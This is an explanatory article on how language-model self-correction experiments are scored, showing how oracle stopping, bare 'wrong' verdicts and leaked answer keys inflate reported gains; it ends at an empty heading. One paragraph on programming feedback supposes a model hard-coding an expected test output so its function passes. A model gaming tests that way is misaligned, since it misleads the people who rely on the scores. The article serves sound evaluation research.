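# Bare "Try Again" Messages and Answer-Key Stopping in Language-Model Self-Correction Experiments

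## What a self-correction experiment is

In research on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), self-correction is a procedure in which a model answers a question, gets a further prompt about its answer, and may then revise it. The model is not retrained in between. It only receives more text, so the method is easy to try. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey methods that improve models through feedback in ordinary language. They put the number of papers on self-correction and related methods at a handful in early 2020 and several hundred today.

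In many of these experiments, a model's reported score goes up when someone tells it "that's wrong, try again". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with. One reasonable explanation is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Another is that in some of the best-known experiments the model never had to notice its own error, because the experimenters checked its answer against the answer key and prompted it again only when it was wrong.

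### One question, followed through the loop

Suppose we ask a model which of these metals melts at the lowest temperature: (A) lead, (B) tin, (C) zinc or (D) aluminium. The right answer is tin, which melts at about 232 °C, but the model picks lead, which melts at about 327 °C.

In most designs, the experimenter next asks the model to review its answer and write down any problems. Some designs skip the review and go straight to asking for a new answer. The model then answers again, usually with the question, its first answer and any review in its context. It may stay with lead, switch to tin, or switch to zinc, which changes the answer without improving it.

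The experimenter also needs a rule for when to stop. The loop can run for a fixed number of rounds, end when the model rates its answer satisfactory, or end at the first answer that matches the answer key. Researchers call any part of an experiment that has access to the correct answer an *oracle*, which is usually the benchmark's answer key, so the third rule is called *oracle stopping*. Under this rule, only wrong answers get a retry. Huang and colleagues use the name *intrinsic self-correction* for the setting where the model has no outside information about whether its first answer was right and must decide for itself whether to keep it.

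The difference matters most when the model's first answer is correct. If the model had picked tin, oracle stopping would have ended the process with that answer. In the intrinsic setting, the model must review tin as it would any other answer, and it may well switch to a wrong one.

Two rates describe what happens over a whole test. The *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after the retry. The *retention rate* is the share of initially right answers that are still right after it. If *a* is the share of questions the model gets right at first, *t* the retention rate and *r* the recovery rate, then

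final score = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. When asked to reconsider, it keeps 90% of its right answers and corrects 15% of its wrong ones, so its score stays at 54 + 6 = 60. With oracle stopping, the same model never reconsiders its 60 right answers, so *t* equals 1 by construction and the score rises to 60 + 6 = 66. An experimenter could truthfully report a six-point gain from self-correction, even though the model gains nothing when it has to reconsider every answer.

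A score under oracle stopping also cannot fall, because the gain is (1 − *a*) × *r*, which is zero at worst. Raising scores on every benchmark would normally be impressive, but this rule nearly guarantees it, so only the size of the gain is informative.

### Verdicts and diagnostic content

Feedback on an answer can include a verdict, diagnostic content, or both. A *verdict* states whether the answer is right or wrong. *Diagnostic content* is anything the feedback adds about where or why the answer fails. For the metals question, "that is wrong" is a bare verdict, while "you have tin melting at a higher temperature than lead, check that" adds a diagnosis. Tayal and colleagues give a typical example from arithmetic, "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4", which both locates the mistake and gives the correction.

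A model has to reason about metals to use a diagnosis, but it can use a verdict just by striking out lead and picking from the remaining options. The *elimination baseline* is the score from guessing at random among the options not yet ruled out by a "wrong" verdict. Here it is one in three, because three options remain. A model with even a vague second preference should beat it.

Feedback also has a *valence*, which is how positive or negative it is, apart from what it says about the task. An experimenter can vary valence independently of correctness by replying "Terrible answer" or "Well done" whether or not the answer is right.

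A *content-free retry prompt* is a message, such as "Try again", that carries at most a verdict on the answer. Whether it carries one depends on when the experimenter sends it. If the experimenter sends it only after errors, receiving it means that the answer is wrong, whatever the wording. It gives no evidence about whether the answer is correct if the experimenter sends it after every answer.

The model doesn't know the experimenter's rule, but its score can benefit from the rule anyway. People mostly say "try again" to someone who has just got something wrong, so a model trained on human text could easily learn to drop its answer when it is told to try again. This habit can lose right answers if some of the prompts follow them, but under oracle stopping none do. A model that abandoned any answer when prompted would therefore appear to be good at self-correction in such an experiment.

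### Recursive criticism and improvement

Two papers from March 2023 did much to establish the practice. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced a method called Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). They mainly wanted to get a language model to operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their main claim was that RCI beat earlier supervised and reinforcement-learning systems on MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks, with only a handful of demonstrations per task. The reasoning tests that later drew criticism were supporting evidence.

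In the reasoning version, the model gets two prompts after its first answer. The first is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the second asks it to improve the answer based on the problems it found. In the worked example, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice their combined salary. The model first gives the family's total as $30,000, which is the mother's salary alone. In its review, the model correctly identifies the problem without being told what it is, noting that everyone's income should count. Its second answer is $45,000, which is correct.

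But Kim and colleagues ran at most two such loops per question and stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. The review prompt presupposes a fault in the answer, and this was always true because the stopping rule meant that the model reviewed only wrong answers.

An earlier version of the paper reports gains of 1.6 to 15 points across all eight reasoning benchmarks. Huang and colleagues cite two of these gains, about 7 points on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and about 15 on CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). The GSM8K gain is about 7 points in every version of the paper, but the CommonSenseQA gain differs between versions.

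| Benchmark and version of the paper | First answer (%) | After RCI (%) | Gain (points) | Wrong answers rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, earlier | 78.35 | 85.43 | 7.08 | 33% |
| GSM8K, final | 77.95 | 85.43 | 7.48 | 34% |
| CommonSenseQA, earlier | 53.15 | 68.11 | 14.96 | 32% |
| CommonSenseQA, final | 64.56 | 68.11 | 3.55 | 10% |

The last column is the recovery rate within two rounds, which follows from the other figures because oracle stopping fixes retention at 100%. On CommonSenseQA the score after RCI is identical in both versions. Only the starting point moved, by more than 11 points, and three quarters of the gain went with it. Anyone who quotes the 15-point figure is quoting a baseline that the final version, of November 2023, no longer contains. (In an appendix to that version Kim and colleagues also report that without outside feedback RCI did no better than plain prompting.)

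The loop worked differently in the computer tasks, so none of this applies to them. The system checked whether an instruction had a form the computer could execute. If it did not, the model got the message "This action does not match the regular expressions" and another try, up to a limit of three. That message contains a verdict and a reason, and a program can produce it without being able to solve the task.

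### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) studies agents, which are models that take a series of actions, such as running searches or moving through a simulated house. The system has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that judges the attempt, and a self-reflection step in which the model writes a short account of what went wrong after a failure and what to do differently. The system keeps that text in memory and resets the environment, and the agent starts over. Tayal and colleagues credit this work with the term "verbal reinforcement learning".

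Shinn and colleagues deliberately limited the outside feedback to a verdict of success or failure, even where the environment offered more, so that the agent would have to work out the diagnostic content itself. The reflection prompt for the household tasks begins with "You were unsuccessful in completing the task", followed by a request for a new plan that accounts for the mistake.

On AlfWorld, a text-based household simulator, the agent reportedly solved 63% of 134 tasks on the first attempt and 97% within 12 trials, compared with 75% for an agent that retried without reflecting. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, its score rose from 32% to 54% over seven trials (51% in the abstract of the first version), while the agent without reflection stayed at 34%. The final version reports improvements over the baselines of 22 percentage points on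 AlfWorld, 20 on HotPotQA and 11 on programming problems.

These three results differed in how much they depended on correct answers. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and reflected when its code failed them. In AlfWorld, reflection was triggered by simple rules, such as detecting that the agent kept repeating a useless action, or by a language model's judgement of the attempt. For HotPotQA, the system compared each final answer with the answer key by exact match, showed the agent the line "Answer is INCORRECT" when they differed, and ran further trials only on the failed questions. The agent therefore received an explicit verdict in addition to oracle stopping.

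Exact match is also not a *sound verifier*, meaning a checker that accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one, because it rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. Some of the "corrections" on HotPotQA may therefore be changes of phrasing. Shinn and colleagues tried matching by meaning instead, but gave it up because it accepted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones, and a person then had to sort out the errors.

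They saw that retrying might succeed by luck alone, so they built a comparison for it. Their baseline agent also retried the questions it had failed, but with no mention of the earlier attempt, a procedure known as *blind resampling*. It solved no additional HotPotQA questions. Since both agents had the same stopping rule, that rule alone can't explain the 20-point difference. But the comparison has two weaknesses. In the example they print, the baseline agent repeated the same two searches and got the same results, so its retry was hardly a fresh attempt. The reflecting agent also had two advantages at once, since it was told that it had failed and had its own written analysis. The first version of the paper includes no HotPotQA run in which the agent was told only that it had failed.

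Two of the published transcripts show how much this can matter. In one, from an AlfWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp and failed after trying to use the lamp at the wrong desk. Its reflection recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next trial it went straight there and succeeded. The agent used what it had learned about the room, which is how the method is supposed to work.

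The other transcript concerns a HotPotQA question about which of two musicians, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty, has been a member of more bands. The model counted six bands for Craig and seven for Doherty, and answered Doherty. After being told "incorrect", it counted seven for each and concluded from this tie that Craig had been in more, which matched the answer key. With only two possible answers, the word "incorrect" reveals the correct one, and the model's reasoning contributed nothing to the result. One transcript can't establish how often this happened, but the final score counts such a case the same as a correction the model reached by reasoning.

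Huang and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains in both papers to the use of correct labels, and report that the gains vanish without them. The labels help in two separate ways. The stopping rule keeps answers that were already right from being changed, and the verdict rules out answers that were wrong. Any improvement from the model re-examining the problem is additional, which leaves open how much of a reported gain comes from the model, the verdict, and the stopping rule.

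## Finding where the correct answer enters the experiment

One way an answer key can raise a self-correction score is through the stopping procedure. Oracle stopping protects right answers even when the model ignores the message completely, so changes to wrong answers can only raise the score or leave it the same. Huang and colleagues observe that labels used in this way "prevent the model from altering a correct answer". They consider preventing such changes the key to successful self-correction, and here the stopping rule does it for the model.

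The other way information about the correct answer can enter is through the message, since telling the model that its answer is wrong lets it rule that answer out. Unlike the stopping rule, this helps only if the model acts on the message.

### Separating the two routes

Most experiments use both routes at once, so a single before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. A two-by-two design separates them by varying whether the answer key decides which answers get a retry and, independently, whether the message contains a truthful verdict or a neutral request to reconsider.

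Consider again the model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and, when neutrally asked to reconsider, keeps 90% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. Suppose that truthfully telling the model whether each answer is right raises these rates to 95% and 25%. These invented figures give the following final scores.

| | Neutral message | Truthful verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model reconsiders every answer | 54 + 6 = 60 | 57 + 10 = 67 |
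| Model reconsiders only wrong answers (oracle stopping) | 60 + 6 = 66 | 60 + 10 = 70 |

With neutral messages after every answer, the experiment measures intrinsic self-correction, which yields no gain here. Adding oracle stopping while keeping the messages neutral measures how much the stopping procedure alone adds to the score. *VRL-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on computer-control tasks, has a similar baseline that compares written reflections with simply trying again under the same trial budget. Giving truthful verdicts after every answer, without oracle stopping, measures how the model uses reliable information when it is free to misuse it. Combining oracle stopping with verdicts produces the score that papers most often report.

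The two contributions overlap, because a model that is told "that is correct" will usually keep its answer, which is also what the stopping rule ensures. In the table, oracle stopping adds six points when the messages are neutral but only three when they include verdicts. Verdicts add seven points without oracle stopping and four with it. There is no single correct way to divide the ten-point gain, so an experimenter should report all four scores.

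### Entry through the procedure

The stopping rule is the easiest entry point to find when authors state it, as Huang and colleagues do for their own runs with labels. An experimenter can get the same effect without a loop by marking the whole test once and having the model retry only the questions it got wrong, as Renze and Guven did when they compared kinds of self-reflection. If the model above fixes 30% of its errors this way, it gains 12 correct answers, for a total of 72. Its score as a self-corrector is still unknown, because nobody asked it to reconsider the 60 answers it got right the first time.

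The answer key can also enter at scoring, if a question counts as solved when any attempt was right. Suppose a model correctly answers tin, then reviews its answer and switches to lead. Its final answer is wrong, but the question still counts as solved. Later revisions can't lose a right answer under this rule, even if the loop runs for a fixed number of rounds and never consults the key, because the scorer picks out the right attempt afterwards. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for the code-breaking game Mastermind. The agent plays three episodes with the same hidden code, and one win is enough. That is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can crack the code within three episodes, but an agent that wins once and then loses twice gets the same score as one that wins every time.

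### Entry through the wording

Some prompts imply a verdict without stating one, as RCI's review prompt did. The reflection prompt in *RSMeM* (2026), a paper on agents that analyse satellite and aerial data, is more explicit. It begins its diagnosis with "You were unsuccessful either because" and lists possible causes, such as an invalid answer format or running out of reasoning steps. A program could detect every listed cause without knowing the correct answer. The wording therefore shows that the model receives a verdict, but a reader still has to find out what triggers the prompt before concluding that the verdict came from an answer key.

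Even the wording of a neutral prompt can affect accuracy. For their tests without labels, Huang and colleagues wrote a prompt that begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect" and asks for any serious problems. After one round, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with this prompt, but only to 58.0% with one that asked the model to verify its answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the first prompt did better, with 37.5% against 24.0% for the second. Neither prompt carried any information about correctness, so an experimenter who uses only one wording in the neutral cells may be measuring the effect of that wording.

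Just asking a model to answer again can suggest that its earlier answer was wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, wanted to remove this hint along with all outside feedback. In their single-round design, the model answers the question four times independently and critiques each answer separately. It then sees all four answers with their critiques and gives a final answer. The researchers use the answer key only for scoring.

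With GPT-3.5, the results were mixed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a measure of similarity to good reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2% when people marked the answers. When the model received its four answers without the critiques, HotpotQA accuracy was 80.8%, so the critiques seem to have caused the drop.

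Li and colleagues also tried the usual iterative version, in which each new answer follows the earlier ones in the same conversation, and saw no significant difference between the designs. This matches the TruthfulQA scores with critiques, which ended near 73 in both designs. It is hard to reconcile with HotpotQA, where accuracy without critiques was 69.7% in the iterative version and 80.8% in the single-round one. This 11-point gap would be expected if the model took repetition as a sign of error and gave up right answers. The single-round design may still give some of that hint, since its final prompt is laid out as a conversation in which the user repeats the question after each answer.

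Their follow-up analysis helps explain why oracle stopping makes reflection look so effective. Reflection on HotpotQA helped mainly when most of the model's initial answers were wrong. To test this more evenly, they mixed in answers the model had given to altered versions of the source text. Reflection then stopped helping once about 20% of the answers were right for easy questions, 30% for medium ones and 50% for hard ones. An experimenter with an answer key can use reflection only on the questions where it is most likely to help.

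The model could not make that selection itself. Li and colleagues asked it to rate its understanding, from −5 to 5, of 20 questions it had answered wrong all ten times and 20 it had answered right all ten times. It typically gave itself 4 or 5 in both groups.

### Entry through the content of the feedback

In programming experiments, the same tests often provide both the feedback and the score. Suppose a model writes a function that finds the day after a given date, and a failed test returns "expected 29 February 2024, got 1 March 2024". The model now has the correct answer to one of the cases that decide its score. It could fix how the function handles leap years or hard-code the answer for that date, and the function would pass the test either way. Using separate tests for feedback and scoring would expose the hard-coded answer.

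*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tries to keep scoring material out of the model's reflections. Its prompt for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, restricts the model to the task instruction and the record of its own actions. The prompt declares the hidden verifier, the benchmark tests and the oracle solution unavailable and forbids the model to guess or reconstruct them. Such rules can hide the contents of the tests while still revealing whether the model passed. The paper's prompt for another benchmark, Claw-Eval, asks the model to learn from "the failed trajectory", so the model knows that it failed.

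Error messages can reveal more than whether an answer is wrong. Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested how well models repair rejected requests to a recipe-conversion service. One condition gave a plain-English diagnosis of each error. Another added a machine-readable suggestion containing the fix. In an early version of the experiment, models did about equally well in both conditions, which would have meant the suggestions were useless.

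The actual reason was that the diagnoses already contained the fixes, including brand names and calculated quantities. The researchers removed these, but the gap still didn't widen as expected. The task descriptions were a second leak. The experiment's code pasted notes written for the experimenter into the model's prompt, including "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream", so the model received part of the answer key in every condition.

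Canedo and Chethan then wrote a script that collects known fixes from the validator's data, adds a hand-made list of giveaways (such as the scaling ratio "1.625"), and searches for them in every task field the model can see. With both leaks closed, suggestions raised the success rate from 60.0% to 96.7% on one Anthropic model and from 46.7% to 86.7% on another. On OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the rise from 50.0% to 63.3% could have been due to chance, with 30 attempts per condition.

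Here the leak hid an effect by helping the control group, whereas oracle stopping usually inflates effects. The audit takes little effort, so any comparison of feedback messages could include a similar one. A string search will miss subtler help, though. Canedo and Chethan acknowledge that "coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine" still narrows the options for a capable model, and in a meringue task the diagnosis alone amounted to a full instruction.

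### Signs in a published paper

Authors don't always state their stopping rule, but the results can show signs that it used the answer key. The clearest sign is accuracy that never falls from one round to the next, for any model or task. Another is that no right answers turn wrong. Huang and colleagues count such changes in their runs without labels, and on GSM8K they found that GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. If a paper reports only how many errors the model corrected, its experiment may not have allowed right answers to turn wrong.

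The number of model calls can also show whether an experiment used the correct answers to decide when to stop. In the runs without labels, every question takes three calls for one round of self-correction and five for two. Under oracle stopping, a question that the model gets right at first takes one call, so the average number of calls depends on accuracy.

None of these signs is proof by itself. A model could improve in every round without help, and counting a question as correct if any attempt succeeds produces the same rising curve with a fixed number of calls. But if the same checker marks every round, a fall in accuracy rules out both oracle stopping and any-attempt scoring.

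### KOR-Bench

Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) built *KOR-Bench*, a reasoning test of 1,250 questions based on newly written rules, such as unfamiliar ciphers and invented arithmetic operations, so that models could not rely on memorised knowledge. They report that all 16 models in their self-correction experiment improved significantly, by 10.36% on average.

The retry message was always "Your answer is incorrect, please check your answer and provide a correct one." This is a bare verdict because it gives no reason for the rejection. Models gave a first answer and up to four corrections per question. Only the answers extracted from earlier rounds went back into the conversation.

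We have to infer the stopping rule. Ma and colleagues define the correction rate as the number of problems corrected in a round divided by the number "still unresolved" from the previous round. This definition doesn't count right answers that turn wrong, which suggests that solved problems left the loop. If they had stayed, the models would also have received "Your answer is incorrect" after right answers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which started at 59%, the message would have been false more often than true in the first round, and it would be surprising for every model to have improved anyway. The experiment almost certainly belongs in the cell with both oracle stopping and a verdict.

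Oracle stopping affects how to interpret some of the paper's findings. The abstract describes two rounds of self-correction as optimal, but under oracle stopping further rounds can't lower the score. The correction rate does decline, but some decline is likely whatever the model does, because the easier errors are corrected first and the harder ones remain.

The highest correction rate, 44.05% in the first round, came from questions about fictional worlds where the correct answer differs from the real-life one. These questions are multiple-choice, so a verdict that the answer is wrong removes one of a few options, often the most tempting one. GPT-4o got 8% of these questions wrong, and real-life answers made up 4.8 of those 8 percentage points. A model could do well here by dropping the familiar answer and choosing again.

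The 10.36% therefore measures how much these models gain from a checker that has the answer key. Sending a neutral message after every answer would show how much of that gain remains without the key.

### "Verdict: INCORRECT" in a 2026 agent paper

Most of the paper by Chandra and colleagues concerns a different procedure, although its published prompts contain the line "Verdict: INCORRECT", which suggests the same problem. An agent experiments on training problems and distils the results into a bank of written skills. On the reasoning tasks, the model that writes the skills sees whether each training answer was correct. The researchers then freeze the bank and test it on 100 new problems, for which the model gets the skills but no verdict. On MathGAP, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 86.3%. The answer key affects that result only through the training problems,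 as in ordinary supervised learning.

A version of Reflexion built for comparison allows three trials per reasoning problem. When a checker marks a trial as failed, a second model (the reflector) receives the problem, the attempted solution and the verdict, and writes a lesson of at most five sentences without revealing the correct answer. The next trial's prompt includes the lesson and the statement "You have attempted this exact problem before and failed". The checker therefore determines which problems get a lesson, and both models receive the verdict.

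How much this matters depends on the task. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, a program can check a solution using only the rules, so this check would be available in real use. For an arithmetic word problem, the checker would normally need the correct answer.

Chandra and colleagues' physics puzzles show that it can be hard to isolate the benefit of reflection even when the feedback is legitimate. The agent places a ball in a simulated scene, and the simulator reports whether the goal was met, which the agent is supposed to know. In the Reflexion version, the agent gets a second trial only if the first fails, and success in either counts. On a catapult puzzle, this agent solved 21.3% of the test scenes, compared with 11.0% for an agent with a single trial. The difference combines the benefit of the written reflection with that of a fresh start. Chandra and colleagues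 note that when the reflector returns nothing, the second trial is equivalent to starting again from scratch. A control of that kind is needed to separate the two benefits, but they do not include one among the methods they compare on this puzzle.

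## Calculating what a bare verdict is worth

Readers of a published paper usually can't run all four cells of the two-by-two design, because they don't have access to the models and prompts. But they have the scores before and after the retries, and often the number of answer options and rounds. From these they can calculate how much of a gain a verdict could have produced by itself.

### The accounting identity

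The formula for the final score comes from counting questions. Each question ends up in one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, right and then wrong, or wrong and then right. Only the last two groups change the score. Questions that go from wrong to right make up a share *r* of the initially wrong answers, and questions that go from right to wrong make up a share 1 − *t* of the initially right ones, so

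change in score = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × (1 − *t*)

Adding *a* to both sides gives back the formula for the final score. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calls the relation "an exact accounting identity, not an empirical model". It holds for any set of questions, however the model works, as long as both answers are marked by the same rule. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already derived it, calling retention the "confidence level" and recovery the "critique score".

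For the score to rise, *r* has to be larger than (1 − *t*) × *a* / (1 − *a*). The factor *a* / (1 − *a*) grows quickly with accuracy. Reitich points out that it is 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. If a model at 95% changes one in ten of its right answers to a wrong one, it loses 9.5 points, and it can gain at most 5 by fixing its errors. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes the same effect in reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. A strong model can therefore be good at fixing its errors and still lose points when it has to review every answer.

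Oracle stopping removes the negative term of the identity, so it adds exactly *a* × (1 − *t*) to final accuracy. This is the share of questions on which the model would otherwise have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues measured both rates without an oracle, mostly by asking each question a second time, so their results show how large this term can be. On GSM8K, the open model Llama3-8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, and would have reached 84.0% with oracle stopping. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, but with oracle stopping and the same recovery rate it would have risen to 95.1%.

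The stopping rule can also change which retry prompt looks best. Yang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B with two alternatives to simply repeating the question, one encouraging confidence in the answer and one encouraging criticism of it. The table uses their rates for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the model's initial accuracy is 62.3%. The two score columns are calculated from the identity.

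| Retry prompt | Retention (%) | Recovery (%) | Score if the model reconsiders every answer (%) | Score with oracle stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeated question | 86.0 | 29.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| Encourages confidence | 96.1 | 8.9 | 63.2 | 65.7 |
| Encourages criticism | 54.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 | 85.8 |

The critical prompt makes the model less accurate than no retry at all, yet with oracle stopping it would show a gain of more than 23 points and easily score highest in the comparison. The model behaves the same way in the last two columns, since it gets the same prompt on the same wrong answers in both. A researcher who tunes a retry prompt under oracle stopping will tend to select prompts that make the model abandon its answers.

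One advantage of a known stopping rule is that readers can calculate the recovery rate from the published totals. Reitich does this for GPT-4 on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, where Huang and colleagues report a rise from 191 right answers to 195 with oracle stopping. No right answer could change, so the model corrected exactly four of its nine errors. That is a recovery rate of 44%, but with only nine errors, a single question moves it by 11 points. In the run without labels, where the score fell to 183, the totals are compatible with anything from no corrections to nine.

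Oracle stopping makes a large difference over several rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats retention (*t*) and recovery (*r*) as constant from round to round. Under that assumption, the score settles at *r* / (1 − *t* + *r*) wherever it started. For the invented model with 90% retention and 15% recovery, this limit is 60%, the same as its starting score, so more rounds would not improve it. With oracle stopping, the limit is 100% for any recovery rate above zero, and the same model would pass 92% in ten rounds. Real recovery rates fall from round to round, so the score in an actual experiment with oracle stopping would still rise, but more slowly.

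### Guessing among the remaining options

The identity shows what the stopping rule contributes. The recovery rate still combines the effect of the verdict with that of the model's own reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, the elimination baseline provides a comparison for that rate.

Take a question with *m* options and a wrong first answer. A "wrong" verdict leaves *m* − 1 options, one of them right, so a random pick succeeds with probability 1/(*m* − 1). For four options that is the 33.3% that *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) uses as its yardstick. If the pick fails, the next verdict removes another option. The chance of failing once and then succeeding is

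(*m* − 2)/(*m* − 1) × 1/(*m* − 2) = 1/(*m* − 1)

so the second round rescues as many of the original errors as the first. An equivalent procedure is to shuffle the remaining options and try them in order. After *k* rounds the guesser has rescued *k*/(*m* − 1) of the errors, and its score is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*/(*m* − 1)

It reaches 100% after *m* − 1 rounds, when there is nothing left to rule out.

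Huang and colleagues made this comparison in the first version of their paper, from October 2023. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and Huang and colleagues allowed two rounds of correction, so random guessing with oracle stopping corrects half of the errors.

| Model | First answer (%) | Random guessing, two rounds (%) | Self-correction, two rounds (%) | Errors rescued by self-correction |
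|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 19% |

For GPT-3.5, guessing accounts for 12.1 of the 13.9 points. The other 1.8 points are probably not due to chance. GPT-3.5 corrected about 170 of roughly 296 errors, while guessing would correct 148 on average and would reach 170 less than once in a hundred experiments. This is some evidence that GPT-3.5 had a useful second preference, or that its review helped it find one.

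GPT-4 corrected 7 of 36 errors, while guessing would average 18, and the gap is far too large to be bad luck. The guesser has an advantage because it never returns to a rejected option. GPT-4 could easily do so, since the review prompt only implied that the answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues also found, in their runs without labels, that GPT-4 was more inclined than GPT-3.5 to keep its first answer.

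GPT-4's 19% could also reflect errors that are harder to correct, though repeated answers seem the likelier cause. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that, without outside feedback, two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. But a model that guesses among the options not yet rejected should still get about 50% here. To score 19% without repeating rejected answers, GPT-4 would have to choose wrong options over the right one on most of these questions, which can happen when questions are badly written or misleading. Counting repeated answers in the logs would settle which explanation is right.

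Kim and colleagues' often-cited self-correction gain on CommonSenseQA, also measured over two rounds, is smaller than random guessing would have achieved using the same verdicts. RCI rescued 32% or 10% of the wrong answers, depending on the version of the paper, while guessing would have rescued 50%. From the final version's starting score, guessing would have reached about 82%, compared with 68% for RCI.

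In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the guesser scores 100% after four rounds, whichever model's answers it starts from. They removed the comparison table from the main text of the paper's second version but kept the self-correction scores, with a warning that these indicate only "an oracle's performance". The warning is correct, but the table also showed how large the problem is.

Beating the elimination baseline doesn't prove that the model reasoned, either. If a model's first choice on the metals question is lead and its second is tin, it gets the retry right by moving down its list, using what it already knew about metals. The baseline separates the effect of the verdict from the effect of the model's knowledge, but separating that knowledge from any new thinking takes a further comparison.

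### The verdict in bits

Information theory gives another way to put a size on the verdict. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely, the reply is less of a surprise on average and carries less. For someone who knows only that the model is right with probability *a*, a truthful verdict carries

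−*a* × log₂(*a*) − (1 − *a*) × log₂(1 − *a*) bits

This quantity is the entropy of the model's accuracy, and it peaks at one bit when *a* is 50%. It is about 0.80 bits for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA (75.8% accuracy) and about 0.26 bits for GPT-4 on GSM8K (95.5%). A verdict adds less information than this if the model's own confidence already helps predict which of its answers are wrong.

A bare verdict supplies at most one bit, but how much that matters depends on how much information is missing. GPT-3.5 is wrong on 24.2% of CommonSenseQA questions. If each of the other four options is then equally likely to be right, identifying the right one takes two more bits. The total uncertainty about the right answer is therefore 0.80 + 0.242 × 2, or about 1.28 bits. The verdict supplies 0.80 bits, more than 60% of the total.

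When a question has only two options, the verdict "wrong" gives away the answer, as in the Reflexion transcript about the two musicians. BoolQ's yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. Even with the critical prompt from Yang and colleagues, Llama3-8B corrected only 62.3% of its errors on BoolQ, whereas a model given truthful verdicts could correct all of them by switching its answer after every "wrong". Self-correction experiments should probably avoid two-option questions, or at least report them separately.

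A verdict supplies a smaller share of the missing information when there are many possible answers. If a model is right half the time, and 999 other answers are equally likely when it is wrong, the uncertainty is about 6 bits and a verdict supplies one of them. This is why the same one-word message can be nearly the whole answer on one test and almost useless on another, although bits don't convert directly into points on a benchmark.

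### Repeated tries at open answers

For open answers there is usually no list of options to count, so the elimination baseline needs a replacement. The natural one is what repeated attempts would achieve with the same stopping rule. Let *p* be the probability that the model gets a particular question right on a fresh attempt. The chance that all of *k* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

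1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The expected score is the average of this quantity over the questions. Using the model's overall accuracy in place of *p* can give a badly wrong result. For example, a model might score 50% on its first try at each of two tests and be allowed up to three tries per question, including the first.

| Test | One try (%) | Three tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has *p* = 0.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
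| Half the questions have *p* = 0.9, half have *p* = 0.1 | 50 | 63.5 |

On the second test, accuracy rises from 90% to 99.9% on the easy questions, which have little room to improve, and only from 10% to 27.1% on the hard ones. In general, for a given average accuracy, retries help most when all the questions are equally hard for the model. They don't help at all if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong.

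So 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k* is a ceiling on what independent attempts can do, and a reported score above it would be evidence of something better than resampling. Scores below it are hard to interpret. With oracle stopping and two retries, GPT-4 rose from 49% to 59% on the HotpotQA questions that Huang and colleagues tested. Three independent tries could have produced anything from 49% to about 87%, depending on how *p* varied across questions. The ten-point gain is well inside that range. The two averages alone can't narrow the range, so an experimenter has to sample each question several times.

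On an open-ended question, a verdict can still add something beyond permission to try again. Suppose a model answers a word problem correctly 30% of the time, gives one tempting wrong answer 60% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the remaining 10%. If its first answer is the tempting one, a fresh attempt would succeed 30% of the time. If the model is instead told "wrong" and drops that answer, keeping the others in proportion, its chance of success is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The second try therefore adds 30 percentage points, and the verdict adds another 45.

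If the wrong answers are scattered, with each coming up only 1% of the time, ruling one out raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to just over 30%. A bare verdict on an open question is therefore most useful against a mistake that the model keeps making. Fresh attempts are also most likely to repeat that kind of mistake, so in an experiment with many such mistakes, telling the model "that is wrong" could work much better than silent resampling, even if the model doesn't reason about the error.

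### A large gain on GPQA and a small one on AIME

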